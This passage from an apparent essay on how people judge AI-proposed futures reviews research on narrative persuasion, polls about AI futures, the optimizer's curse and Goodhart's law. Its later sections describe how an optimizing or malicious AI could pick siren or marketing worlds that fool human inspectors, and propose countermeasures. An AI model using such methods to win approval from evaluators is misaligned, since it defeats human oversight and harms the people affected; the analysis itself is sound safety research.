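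Appel and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which an AI label made stories set in the present about 0.45 standard deviations less absorbing. The label had less effect on science fiction, which may be closer to a description of a city thirty years from now. If an AI wrote both of the council's pages, a label might weaken them equally and leave their ranking unchanged. It would be more likely to change the ranking if a person had written one of them.

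A newer system helps people write the story themselves. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked participants about their lives, and an AI used the answers to write the opening of a story in which a policy risk had become real for them. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes while the AI suggested phrases. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was that cuts to science funding had left the participant waiting 14 months for a medical specialist. In the other, with 894 people, it was that a cyberattack had disabled satellites.

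Compared with reading an expert-written story, this made the risks feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for the related policies rose by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security. The funding stories did not raise support significantly compared with using the system to write about something unrelated. Participants knew they were writing with an AI, but their opinions of AI made no difference to the effects. In the funding experiment, attitudes changed mainly among people who had known little about the subject. This is worrying for supervision because evaluators will know little about many of the futures they have to judge.

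Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured absorption, which explained less of the change in attitudes than the feeling that the issue was personally relevant did. They tested the system as a whole, so the results do not show how much of its effect came from the AI's suggestions, the personal details or the act of writing.

### What a list leaves out

The council would lose information if it banned stories to keep them from swaying evaluators like this and allowed only lists and tables. A list can give the length of the commute and school closing times without showing how these affect a family's afternoon.

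People who wrote about the satellite attack often noticed connections of this kind. About a third of their useful comments on what had worked concerned things they had not realised they depended on, such as satellites for card payments, so they learned something true. Most experiments on narrative persuasion measure how far beliefs move towards a story, not whether they become more accurate. Appel and Richter's study is an exception, because the claims in the story were false.

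Stories can also help people understand one another. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) compared AI-written stories based mainly on people's experiences with stories based mainly on their opinions. Readers of the experience-based stories reported more respect and trust towards people with different views. A councillor who has never met a fishing family might judge the move better after reading about one, but the family could still be wrong, even if the story leads the councillor to trust them.

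A story about a resident's ordinary day on the ridge might even correct some earlier errors by making forecasts more moderate, as writing out a normal day did for football fans. A story set ten years after the move could show people who have got used to it, the kind of adjustment that healthy people seem to overlook when they imagine dialysis. Nobody has tested either idea on outcome descriptions.

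Stories about ordinary days are less absorbing, however. Green and Brock wrote a version of the mall story in which a clown blows bubbles and Katie giggles instead of being murdered. It was just as long as the original, but readers' average absorption fell from 73.94 to 62.31 on a scale from 15 to 105. A writer who wants councillors to keep reading therefore has a reason to describe the day the tram broke down rather than an ordinary day.

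Personal stories can also draw attention away from the decision. Some participants in the science funding experiment complained that they focused so much on their own medical problem that they thought less about funding as a policy.

### The ridge as a list and as a day

Suppose an AI system predicts the following about the finished ridge:

- Floods kill one person per decade.
- The journey to work takes 40 minutes longer than it did in the old city.
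- Primary schools close at half past three.
- The fish market has gone, and a tram runs to the marsh where the port used to be.
- Eleven residents in twelve are content, and one in twelve would go back if they could.

Now suppose it puts the same facts into a story. Mira leaves work at three, but the tram doesn't reach the school until ten past four. Her father, who sold mackerel at the market until it closed, collects her son instead. He takes the boy to the marsh and shows him where the stall was. Mira likes the ridge, but her father would leave tomorrow.

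The story immediately shows that the commute conflicts with the school's closing time, and that this family manages because the grandfather has lost his job. A reader of the list could work out the conflict but might well miss it. The story can't show how many families have a grandfather nearby. Someone would have to ask the predictor and add the answer to the list.

The low number of flood deaths, on the other hand, barely appears in the story, because on most days nobody drowns. With the sea walls, floods would kill six people per decade, but an ordinary day behind the walls would look just as safe. Rare disasters are much easier to compare in a list.

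The choice of main character matters too. Suppose life on the ridge is worth 75 points to each contented resident and 15 to each of the others. The average is then (11 × 75 + 15)/12 = 70. Let *m* be this average, *c* the value of the main character's life, and *λ* the extra weight that a reader gives to that character. Her score is

r = (1 − λ)m + λc

With λ = 0.1, a story centred on Mira produces a score of 70.5 and one centred on her father produces 64.5, though every fact about the city is the same in both. If life behind the walls is worth 60, the ridge scores higher with either story, but if it is worth 66, the walls score higher than the ridge with the father's story.

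A drop of 5.5 points is close to the average effect in Braddock and Dillard's studies, if councillors' scores have a standard deviation of about 16. This suggests that a typical story would reverse only fairly close decisions, although an AI that searched for the most moving character might have a larger effect.

The council could ask evaluators to score the list first, and then to read days in the lives of twelve residents, one of whom would rather go back. It could ask anyone who changed their score to name the fact that changed it. If that fact was missing from the list, as the problem at the school gate was, someone could check it and add it. If an evaluator could not name a fact, the council could give other people the same facts in a story with a different main character. Scores that changed with the character would suggest that sympathy for one person was affecting the judgement of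 the city.

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real test of the two formats. In this experiment, 1,654 American parents read about two versions of the year 2050, one with strong climate policies and one with little action. Some read a factual report, and others read letters that an AI had written as if from a stranger living in 2050 or from their own child.

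The letters increased empathy with people living in 2050. They also made the good future seem better and the bad one worse. But they did not change support for the climate policies or donations to a tree-planting charity, and a letter from the reader's own child worked no better than one from a stranger.

Parents who read the letters also thought the good future was less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. Experiments on imagining an event would suggest that the letters should make it seem more likely. Powdthavee and colleagues think seeing two contrasting futures in one message may have made the good one look harder to reach.

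The researchers analysed only parents who had opened both futures. This left 659 in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups, so the parents who read both letters may have differed from those who read both parts of the report. The findings about how good and how likely each future seemed came from unplanned analyses.

If those findings hold, a story could make a councillor like the ridge more but believe in it less. Her overall score might then stay the same, and the council would miss both changes unless it asked about liking and belief separately.

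## Judging whole societies unlike our own

A councillor who has a fair idea of how the ridge would feel and how likely it is must still decide whether it would be good. Both of the harbour city's plans lead to a place she would recognise, with jobs, schools, families and a council. But an AI system planning for a century might propose something stranger, such as a city where machines do all the paid work, thirty adults bring up each child together and a lottery picks the council. She might recoil from that city even if she objected to no single sentence of its description.

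### No utopia averaged four out of five

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes one of the few attempts to measure how people react to descriptions of ideal societies. He collected descriptions, mostly from old fiction, and wrote some of his own. He then used the online service Positly to ask several hundred people how appealing the best ones were. None averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale.

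The highest score went to a society built on freedom. People there may do whatever they like as long as they don't interfere with anyone else, everyone can afford whatever they want, and everyone has strong friendships and enjoys their days. This surprised Karnofsky, because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he wrote that centered on government scored very badly.

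Single properties scored higher than whole societies. Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, lists three that each averaged 4.5 or more: no hunger, no violent conflict, and no discrimination by race or gender.

Karnofsky argues that described utopias are unappealing because they sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because people get much of their humour, friendship and sense of purpose from conflict and difficulty, which a perfect society seems to lack. They sound homogeneous because a concrete description has to pick particular ways of spending the day, and a world where everyone lives that way seems to offer no choice. They sound alien because people value more about their present lives than they could list, so a very different society seems to be missing something.

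His example is *Walden Two*, a novel about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess and tennis. Each sentence of a summary seems to him to describe an improvement on life today, but the summary as a whole makes him picture fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

A vaguer description avoids some of this, since readers can assume they would keep whatever they like about their lives. That vagueness may have helped the society built on freedom, but it also means that its raters were probably scoring somewhat different worlds, because each could fill in the details they preferred.

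A simpler explanation is that whole societies give readers more features to object to, so they could score lower even if utopias have no special fault. If a description has ten features, and each independently repels 5% of readers, about 40% of readers will object to at least one.

The survey can't show whether people underrated these societies, because nobody knows their true value. An average of 3.5 could mean that people underrated a wonderful world or that they correctly rated a mediocre one. Karnofsky thinks they likely underrated a wonderful one. He points out that most people living a thousand years ago, or even fifty, could easily have taken a description of today's world for a horrible dystopia. Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in his essay *Eutopia is Scary*, arguing that a better future would make us uncomfortable because it is better.

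History also gives us reason to distrust people's enthusiasm. The forum post *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* observes that supposed utopias from Plato's *Republic* onwards look quite dystopian now, and predicts that our descendants will find our utopias abhorrent. Past generations have also recoiled from changes that later ones welcomed. Both observations assume that the later generation is right, but its members got their values from the world they are judging.

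### What Americans think of futures with AI

Pollsters have recently described AI's hoped-for results to much larger samples. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, selected to represent the adult population. A world without work appealed to 20% of them, while 65% rejected it and 15% were unsure. Some 59% found living in a world run by superintelligent AI unacceptable, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions.

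The forum post *my hobby: running deranged surveys* reports results for a wider range of futures. The surveys used an online polling service and had 200 to 500 respondents each.

| Described future | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Living forever in perfect health and youth | 66% | 14% |
| Everyone works only on what they like and lives well, and robots do the rest | 51% | 25% |
| Better mental abilities for everyone | 42% | 19% |
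| Everyone earns ten times as much, after inflation | 39% | 19% |
| The same freedom from work, with goods that appear by magic | 38% | 34% |
| Cheap, safe and painless changes to anyone's appearance | 23% | 37% |
| Superintelligent AI | 6% | 75% |

Three of these rows describe material plenty. Supporters lead opponents by 26 points when robots provide it, 20 when it comes as higher income and only 4 when it comes by magic. The magic version had the smallest lead even though it was meant to reassure people by making clear that nobody else would lose anything. Results from samples of this size can easily be off by a few points, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Wording may also explain some of immortality's popularity. A commenter on the post noticed that the immortality question asked whether people would choose it for themselves, while others asked whether the world would be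 better if everyone had something.

Even for simple questions about AI, the answers depend on the wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative views than positive ones in all five, although the proportions varied with the wording. In one survey that offered a middle answer, 37% chose it. But according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), the survey behind *AI Governance*, a report from the nonprofit Fathom, found 40% excited about AI, 23% concerned and 35% both. If polls can differ on which view is more common about a technology that most respondents already use, a single score for an unfamiliar society deserves little weight until someone has tried several descriptions of it.

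### Attachment, caution or disagreement

Suppose the councillor gives the city without paid work 2 out of 5. She may simply be attached to the way things are, in which case a supervisor should discount her score. She may suspect that the description leaves out some loss, in which case the supervisor should find her more information. Or she may understand the city well and not want it, in which case the supervisor should respect her verdict.

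The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for attachment in "The Reversal Test" (2006). They were writing about raising human intelligence, but the test applies to anything that can go up or down. A person who thinks that an increase and a decrease would both be bad is claiming that the present level is at or near the best one, and she should be able to explain why. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias, a preference for the present state because it is the present state.

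The size of the change matters. The councillor can reject both a week with no work and a seventy-hour week without being biased. She has more to explain if she thinks thirty-five hours is better than both thirty-four and thirty-six. Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good explanations, such as the cost of switching or the risk of disrupting something people have adapted to.

They also devised a second test that deals with some of those explanations. Suppose a crop disease forces everyone to work ten more hours a week, and the city buys machines that bring the week back to thirty-five hours. Years later the disease dies out. The city can keep the machines and let the week fall to twenty-five hours, or scrap them to keep it at thirty-five. A councillor who would keep them has little reason to oppose the same machines in a city that never had the disease.

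In 2010, Felipe De Brigard tested a reversed version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people say they would refuse to plug in, and philosophers have often concluded that people care about reality as well as about how life feels. De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, and to say whether they would leave it. 87% chose to stay when real life meant a high-security prison, and about half still chose to stay when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

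If they had strongly wanted reality, most of them should have chosen to leave for Monaco, so many seem to have preferred the life they had. They could have had good reasons, since leaving meant losing everyone they knew. Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove this attachment by asking about a stranger who had unknowingly spent every other week in a machine. Students split almost evenly on which life would be best for him, whereas 84% of those given a version of Nozick's original case refused the machine. Part of that difference may come from choosing for somebody else, as a councillor also does.

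Caution is harder to test, because a question can't make people believe its assumptions. Respondents who were wary of immortality often mentioned overpopulation and inequality. When *my hobby: running deranged surveys* asked again, stating that both problems were solved, the answers were almost the same. Perhaps those worries weren't the real ones, or perhaps people didn't believe the problems could be solved. Another commenter compares such questions to a phone call offering half-price car insurance, which most people would turn down even though they think cheap insurance is good.

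Teslo reads the Blue Rose results as a rejection of "AI gone right". But she also thinks people sense that such futures would take away the power they now have through their work and their place in institutions. If so, they are rejecting a future in which something has gone badly wrong, which the pollsters' description didn't rule out. "Nobody has to work" doesn't specify who owns the machines, or what happens to residents who quarrel with the owners.

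Some of the opposition probably reflects a difference in values. Ramamurti, in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, reports another Blue Rose survey, in which 12,000 people considered a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work. Most thought that jobs provide dignity and purpose. Even among younger people, who were keener than average, fewer than 30% welcomed being free to pursue their interests. Respondents also preferred guaranteed jobs to a guaranteed income, which fear of poverty alone would not explain.

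A council could separate the three explanations by varying the description. It could tell one group of evaluators that the city has had no paid work for a century and is thinking of introducing it. If they favour keeping the city as it is, attachment to the way things are explains much of the original score. It could tell another group who owns the machines and how residents can remove the owners from power. A large rise in the score would point to caution. Someone who gives the same answer to every version, and wants the workless city to introduce jobs, very likely values work for its own sake.

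### Choosing to become someone else

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some choices cannot be judged this way.

1. People ordinarily choose between ways of living by imagining what each would be like for them, giving each a value and picking the one with the highest expected value.
2. Nobody can know what some experiences are like before having them. A person who has only ever seen black and white cannot work out what red looks like.
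3. Somebody who doesn't know what an experience is like cannot give it a value of this kind.
4. Some experiences also change what a person cares about most, so a value that she gave them beforehand might not be the one they would have for her afterwards.
5. Certain large decisions, such as having a first child, involve experiences that do both.

So nobody can make those decisions rationally in the ordinary way. Paul suggests that people can still decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Moving to a city where thirty adults share in raising each child could well be such a decision.

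Several philosophers deny the third premise. They argue that a person can learn the value of an experience from people who have had it, just as Gilbert's speed daters learned from another woman's rating. Paul replies that other people's averages may not fit the person deciding, and that someone who runs her life by statistics gives up deciding from her own point of view. This reply is weaker when a council is deciding, because a council chooses for a whole population and needs to know the average. But testimony can't help when nobody has yet lived in the kind of society being judged.

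Richard Pettigrew suggests treating an unknown value like any other uncertainty. If the councillor thinks the new city equally likely to be worth 90 or 20 to her, its expected value is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55. The calculation is easy, but she needs some basis for the 90, the 20 and the odds.

Changing preferences raise a separate problem, which remains even if she can foresee everything. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes giving weight to the values a person has at different times. In a simple version with two times, let *w* be the weight on her later values:

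V = (1 − w) × v_now + w × v_later

Suppose she would score the new city 30 by her present values and 90 by the values she would have after living there, and the present city 55 by both. If *w* is the weight she gives to the later values, the new city scores 30 + 60*w* overall, which is higher than 55 when *w* is above about 0.42. She can't determine what *w* should be from facts about the two cities.

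Giving heavy weight to residents' approval is dangerous, because a society can produce that approval. The characters in *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that breeds and conditions its citizens, praise their world. Max Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, asked 14,866 volunteers which of twelve AI futures they preferred. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises one of them, the "benevolent dictator", as a society that an AI runs under strict rules and that most people there think is a good thing. Before giving their approval any weight, an evaluator would want to know whether residents could have heard the case against the AI, and what happens to those who disapprove.

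Another objection is that Paul's first premise covers only one kind of value. The councillor can know that the new city holds fair elections, or that floods there kill one person per decade, without knowing what living there is like. Paul accepts that such facts can sometimes settle a choice. They probably matter more to someone approving a plan for a million people than to someone deciding whether to have a child.

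Paul's argument also applies less well to gradual change. Karnofsky thinks a person from 300 years ago who lived through every step to the present might feel all right about today's world, even if seeing it all at once would horrify them. This is one reason to leave later choices to the people alive then, whose values will have changed along the way.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

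Ratings of whole societies can also fail to reflect how many individuals are affected. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

This is called scope insensitivity. One way to measure it is to suppose that the amount people will pay grows as *n* to the power *α*, where *n* is the number of birds. If *α* is 1, a hundred times as many birds are worth a hundred times as much. Here the payment rose by a factor of 88/80 = 1.1, so

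α = log(1.1) / log(100) ≈ 0.02

A common explanation is that people picture one bird soaked in oil and pay according to how that makes them feel.

Critics thought the study exaggerated the problem. Exxon had funded it while facing claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and so had an interest in discrediting surveys that put a price on wildlife. The economist Michael Hanemann (1994) objected that the researchers had questioned people in shopping malls, and that the text also gave the deaths as a share of all the birds. The shares ranged from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", which does not sound like a hundredfold difference. Richard Carson (1997) reviewed other surveys and found that in most of them people said they would pay more for a larger benefit. The increase was rarely proportional, but people on ordinary incomes could hardly pay in proportion when the numbers were very large.

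The danger is greatest when evaluators see one description at a time. A description of a dam failure that kills 400 people may upset readers about as much as one that kills 40,000. Showing both descriptions to the same person helps, as it does with other figures that are hard to judge alone.

It is less clear how a score should respond to the number of people living well. If the question is how good life there would be, a city of three million deserves the same score as an equally pleasant city of 300,000. If the question is how much good the plan does in total, population matters a great deal, though not always in favor of the larger city. A comment on *The long-term future: an attitude survey* points out that a larger population will contain more cases of extreme suffering, and that someone who gives those heavy weight may reasonably prefer a smaller one. The evaluator and the people reading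 her score need to know which question she is answering.

### What a list of good properties misses

People agree more about individual properties of a society than about whole societies, especially when the property is the absence of a familiar harm. Readers can picture the world they know without hunger, whereas accepting a whole society without hunger might also mean accepting communal childcare.

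Some of this agreement disappears when people have to give something up to get the properties they favor. Fathom had respondents rate twenty principles for a good future with AI, then attached tradeoffs to the principles, and finally made people choose between competing ones. Axios reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it required the United States to give up control. Nearly everyone thought it important to verify that AI products for children are safe, but people divided over whether to require this before launch or to allow a faster release with monitoring. Child safety and corporate accountability stayed at the top even after respondents had seen the tradeoffs.

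Harder choices can reveal how much of one property people would give up to get more of another. The economics paper quoted in Slashdot's *What Do People Want?* used over a million choices by 3,358 people to estimate the relative value of 126 aspects of wellbeing. It found that family relationships and basic security were important. A council could use weights like these to calculate a society's score from its parts.

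Adding up the parts assumes that a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, discusses the alternative that value is a product of factors. Suppose one city scores 0.9 for safety, 0.9 for friendship and 0.1 for freedom, and another scores 0.6 for each. The first has the slightly higher average, 0.63 against 0.60, but if the scores are multiplied, the second scores much higher, 0.22 against 0.08. Even if evaluators agree on every property of both cities, they still need to judge each city as a whole to decide which calculation is right.

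A list of properties can also leave out something important. A planet with no people would have Karnofsky's three best-scoring properties, an end to hunger, violent conflict and discrimination, but nobody would approve it after reading a full description. An evaluator who dislikes a society with excellent properties may therefore have noticed one missing from the list, and the council should ask her what it is before attributing her score to bias. If she answers that nobody in the new city could refuse to share their children, the council should add that to the list so that the other evaluators can rate it too.

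## Choosing the future that looks best

So far the council has compared only two plans. The sceptic's fourth premise was that an AI would magnify evaluators' errors by searching thousands of cities for the one with the highest rating. This creates selection pressure for anything that raises ratings. An error that would rarely matter when comparing two plans can become serious in a large search, because the search is likely to include some cities that people badly overrate.

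### Why the winner disappoints

In the earlier model, a rating *r* is a plan's true value *v* plus the evaluator's error *e*. Suppose *v* and *e* are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances of independent quantities add, so ratings have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

Let *m* be the average size of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. The winner's average rating is then √2 × *m*. Value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any rating:

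E[v | r] = r/2

Here E[v | r] means the average true value of plans with rating *r*.

| Plans searched | Winner's average rating | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

As the council compares more plans, the best-rated one falls further short of its rating, but its actual value still rises. The best-rated of 1,000 plans is worth about twice as much as the best-rated of 10. With this kind of error, the council should expect the plan it chooses to be worse than its rating, but it has no reason to search less.

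Smith and Winkler named this disappointment in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It occurs even if the estimates are right on average, because choosing the highest estimate favours overestimated options. In their example, three options are all truly worth 0 and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, so the highest estimate averages 0.85.

The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ more. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), it falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The curse is therefore strongest when the options are nearly equal and choosing the wrong one does little harm. It can still do harm if the council compares the winner's inflated rating with the city it already has.

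Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it, and to move unreliable estimates further. If the average plan is worth 0, the adjusted estimate is

r × (variance of value) / (variance of value + variance of error)

In the model above, this halves every rating and leaves the order unchanged. The order can change when people judge some plans less reliably than others. Suppose a familiar city has a rating of 1.5 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a city where thirty adults raise each child has a rating of 4 and an error with a standard deviation of 2. The adjusted estimates are 1.2 and 0.8, so the familiar city ranks higher. This adjustment requires knowing how large the errors are, and the surveys of imagined societies couldn't measure them.

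### When more searching does harm

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is too strong for the simple model, where the best-rated plan keeps getting better. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure higher becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful.

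How common extreme errors are partly determines which form applies. If errors follow a bell curve, extreme ones are very rare, so a plan with a very high rating usually has both a fairly high value and a fairly large error. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme results more often. If errors are heavy-tailed and values are not, an extremely high rating is most likely the result of one enormous error.

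Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) for errors that are independent of value. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, then as the required rating rises, the average value of the plans that reach it returns to the average for all plans. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the average value keeps rising.

The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* presents an earlier version of this work. A commenter there objected that ending up where you started is hardly a catastrophe. One reply was that the average plan may be disastrous if a very capable system carries it out. A city picked at random from thousands of machine-made ones could be much worse than leaving the harbour alone.

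Nobody knows whether people's errors about described futures have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that score an AI's text in place of a person, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. Yet earlier research had found that optimising too hard for such scores lowers the real quality of the text. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors depend on value, whereas their proof for light tails assumes that they don't.

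Some features raise ratings at the expense of value. For instance, a city could pay for a beautiful waterfront by closing clinics that the outcome description doesn't mention. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for value and error that follow bell curves but are not independent. If *a* is the variance of value, *b* the variance of error and *c* their covariance (which is negative when errors tend to be higher for worse plans), a plan with a very high rating *r* has an average value of about

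r × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They assume that value varies more than error, which makes the result always positive. If error varies more, with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, ratings still have a variance of 2 and the highest-rated of 1,000 plans still has a rating of about 4.6, but its average value is now −1.1.

The council could discover this problem early, because such ratings would be misleading even for a handful of plans. Ratings that work well for ordinary plans and fail only for the highest-rated ones would be harder to catch. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a simple simulation of this, in which a program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The measure of the program's success underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true performance, but the version that scored highest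 on it had a true score of only 986, while the best version's true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as an illustration, not as evidence about real systems.

Improving people's judgement of only some plans can lead them to choose worse ones. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, people judge very good and very bad plans perfectly but make large, unbiased errors about middling ones. Nearly all the plans with extremely high ratings are then middling, because huge errors about middling plans are more common than plans that deserve such ratings. If people made equally large errors about every plan, a search for high ratings would find better plans.

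### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), Stuart Armstrong applies this reasoning to whole futures. He imagines a malicious AI that must propose future worlds for people to inspect, answer their questions honestly, and carry out whatever they approve. It can do harm only through its choice of worlds, so it looks for a siren world, one that inspectors find irresistible but that hides terrible features.

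Armstrong then removes the malicious AI. Siren worlds are among the possible futures whether or not anybody designs them, so a search through all possible futures would eventually reach one. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A future world is much more complicated than any inspection of it.
2. Some possible worlds therefore do extremely well in an inspection although they are terrible.
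3. An unrestricted search for the world that does best in the inspection favours whatever impresses the inspectors.
4. A world that devotes everything to impressing inspectors will usually do better in the inspection than one that devotes its resources to being good.
5. The winner will therefore probably be a world suited to impressing inspectors, and it may be terrible.

Armstrong calls the winner in the last step a marketing world. It may just neglect whatever doesn't affect the rating, and unlike a siren world, it need not conceal anything dreadful. He compares a world of independently happy people with one where a superintelligence makes puppets act happy. If inspectors can't tell the difference, the puppets will probably score higher, since real people sometimes sulk or ignore a visitor even when their lives are going well.

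A siren plan for the harbour city might make the ridge delightful but depend on forced labour somewhere the inspectors never look. A marketing plan might provide splendid trams and a choir on every corner, but leave the city with poor schools and lonely residents. Every sentence in both plans' outcome descriptions could be true.

Even if the council reads a summary, runs an automated check and then sends someone on a simulated visit, the AI can search for a city that passes all three. A larger search can cancel out the benefit of an extra check. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is a convincing fake and a new check catches 90% of fakes. Only one plan in 100,000 is now a fake that passes, but a search ten times as large will find as many of them as before.

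Studying a future for longer may even make a person's judgment of it worse. Armstrong describes a siren world that seems strange at first, but as the inspector studies it, she feels she is learning what she really values and grows more convinced that the world is good.

The council could keep one check out of the search and apply it only to the winning plan. This works best if the council stops and investigates when the plan fails. If the council instead keeps asking for the next-best plan until one passes, the check has become part of the search.

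### Is it easier to be good than to look good?

A siren world needs terrible features and a way to hide them, so genuinely good worlds may be easier to build and more common. Armstrong accepts that this might make a good world more likely to be chosen if siren worlds were the only danger, but replies that marketing worlds don't need to hide anything. Good worlds also gain little from being common if the search picks the highest-rated world.

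A commenter on Armstrong's post argues that the things people value tend to go together. Someone who designs a car for speed and efficiency will end up with a fairly aerodynamic one, even if they forget to ask for that. Similarly, a society with excellent education and equality would probably have little crime. Armstrong argues that such links can break at the extreme. The commenter had suggested that a society with few abortions would also have less poverty and sexism, but the society with the fewest abortions might have no people.

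The car example is a good reply when someone measures the result, because a brick-shaped car is slow on the road whether or not its designer thought about air resistance. A description of an outcome gives less protection, because a missing clinic lowers a councillor's rating of a city only if she learns that it is missing or sees one of its effects. Her rating is more reliable when the city's hidden faults would damage something she can see.

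### Searching less

Convincing fakes may be too rare to appear in a limited search. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is a fake with a rating of 8 and a true value of −10, and the rest follow the simple model. A search that includes a fake will almost always choose it.

| Plans searched | Chance of including a fake | Winner's average value without fakes | Winner's average value with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
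| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.7 | −5.3 |

These figures are invented, but they show that searching more can help at first and then do great harm. Of the four searches, the one through 100 plans does best. In practice, the council wouldn't know how common fakes are, so it couldn't calculate where to stop. Armstrong similarly says that a search through a thousand random worlds would be unlikely to include a fake, but also unlikely to include a good world. He guesses that finding good ones would mean searching at least a trillion.

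Another approach is to accept any option that is good enough, which economists call satisficing. Suppose the council faces the same fakes and picks at random from all the plans rated above 2. About one in 800 of these plans is a fake, and their average value is 1.3 however many plans the AI searches. The council gives up some value but is safer. It must also set the threshold low, because nine out of ten plans rated above 6 are fakes.

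Satisficing fails if fakes are common. One commenter worries that an AI with slightly wrong goals would create an attractive but bad future, and that such AIs are more likely than ones with the right goals. If one plan in 20 were a fake, fakes would make up about 40% of the plans rated above 2. Satisficing also assumes that the plans don't come from a system already trained on people's immediate ratings, because that training is itself a search for plans people approve of.

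Armstrong's third suggestion is to limit the search to futures that people could reach through real decisions. With 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as which charities to support or which of 25 AIs to turn on, there are

2²⁵ = 33,554,432

possible futures. He thinks so few are unlikely to include a marketing world, and that important decisions are much likelier than random sampling to lead somewhere acceptable. At the rate in the table, they would include more than 3,000 fakes, so his suggestion depends on fakes being much rarer among the results of ordinary decisions.

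He also requires that none of the AIs is itself optimised to pass the inspection. Otherwise a single "yes" could bring in a system that searches through far more than 33 million possibilities. A commenter shows how this condition could fail unnoticed. In the example, one decision is whether to buy shares in a small company that years later builds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. That AI will exist only if the inspectors approve the purchase, so it has a reason to make its future look good to them.

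A later commenter asked whether the lesson was to model uncertainty and preferences carefully rather than to avoid optimising. Armstrong largely agreed, but added that some pressure against optimising might still be useful.

### Mistakes that a search could exploit

As when comparing two plans, an error that affects every candidate equally doesn't change which one wins. Errors are dangerous when most evaluators share them and they depend on something the search can change.

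The outcome description is the easiest thing to change. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 versions of the page about the ridge, and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points because they differ in wording, main character and which facts they mention. The best version will score about 3.24 × 5 ≈ 16 points above the average one, even though the city will be no better. That would more than close a ten-point gap between the ridge and the walls. The council can prevent much of this by setting a standard format for the page and having it written by someone who gains nothing from a high score.

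Even with a fixed format, a search can still change the city itself. The psychological research suggests several kinds of city that might score higher than they should.

| Error | What a search might favour |
|---|---|
| Focusing illusion | Attractive, easily described features that matter little in daily life |
| Overlooking how people recover from serious blows | Many small, permanent irritations in place of one painful loss |
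| Scope insensitivity | A rare disaster that kills 40,000 people instead of 400, in exchange for a visible benefit |
| Finding linked details convincing | Plans with many steps that each sound likely |
| Dislike of unfamiliar societies | Cities that keep present-day hardships because they seem normal |

The experiments that found these errors usually compared a few versions of a text and reported average effects. None searched for the description that would fool people most, so the results may greatly understate how badly such a search could mislead them.

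The council could measure this before relying on the ratings. It could pick a real town whose residents are unhappy and have an AI search for the accurate description of it that outsiders rate highest. If that description leads outsiders to rate the town above places where people are content, a high rating for the ridge is weak evidence that anyone should move there.

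## Judging before the outcome, after it, or after a simulation of it

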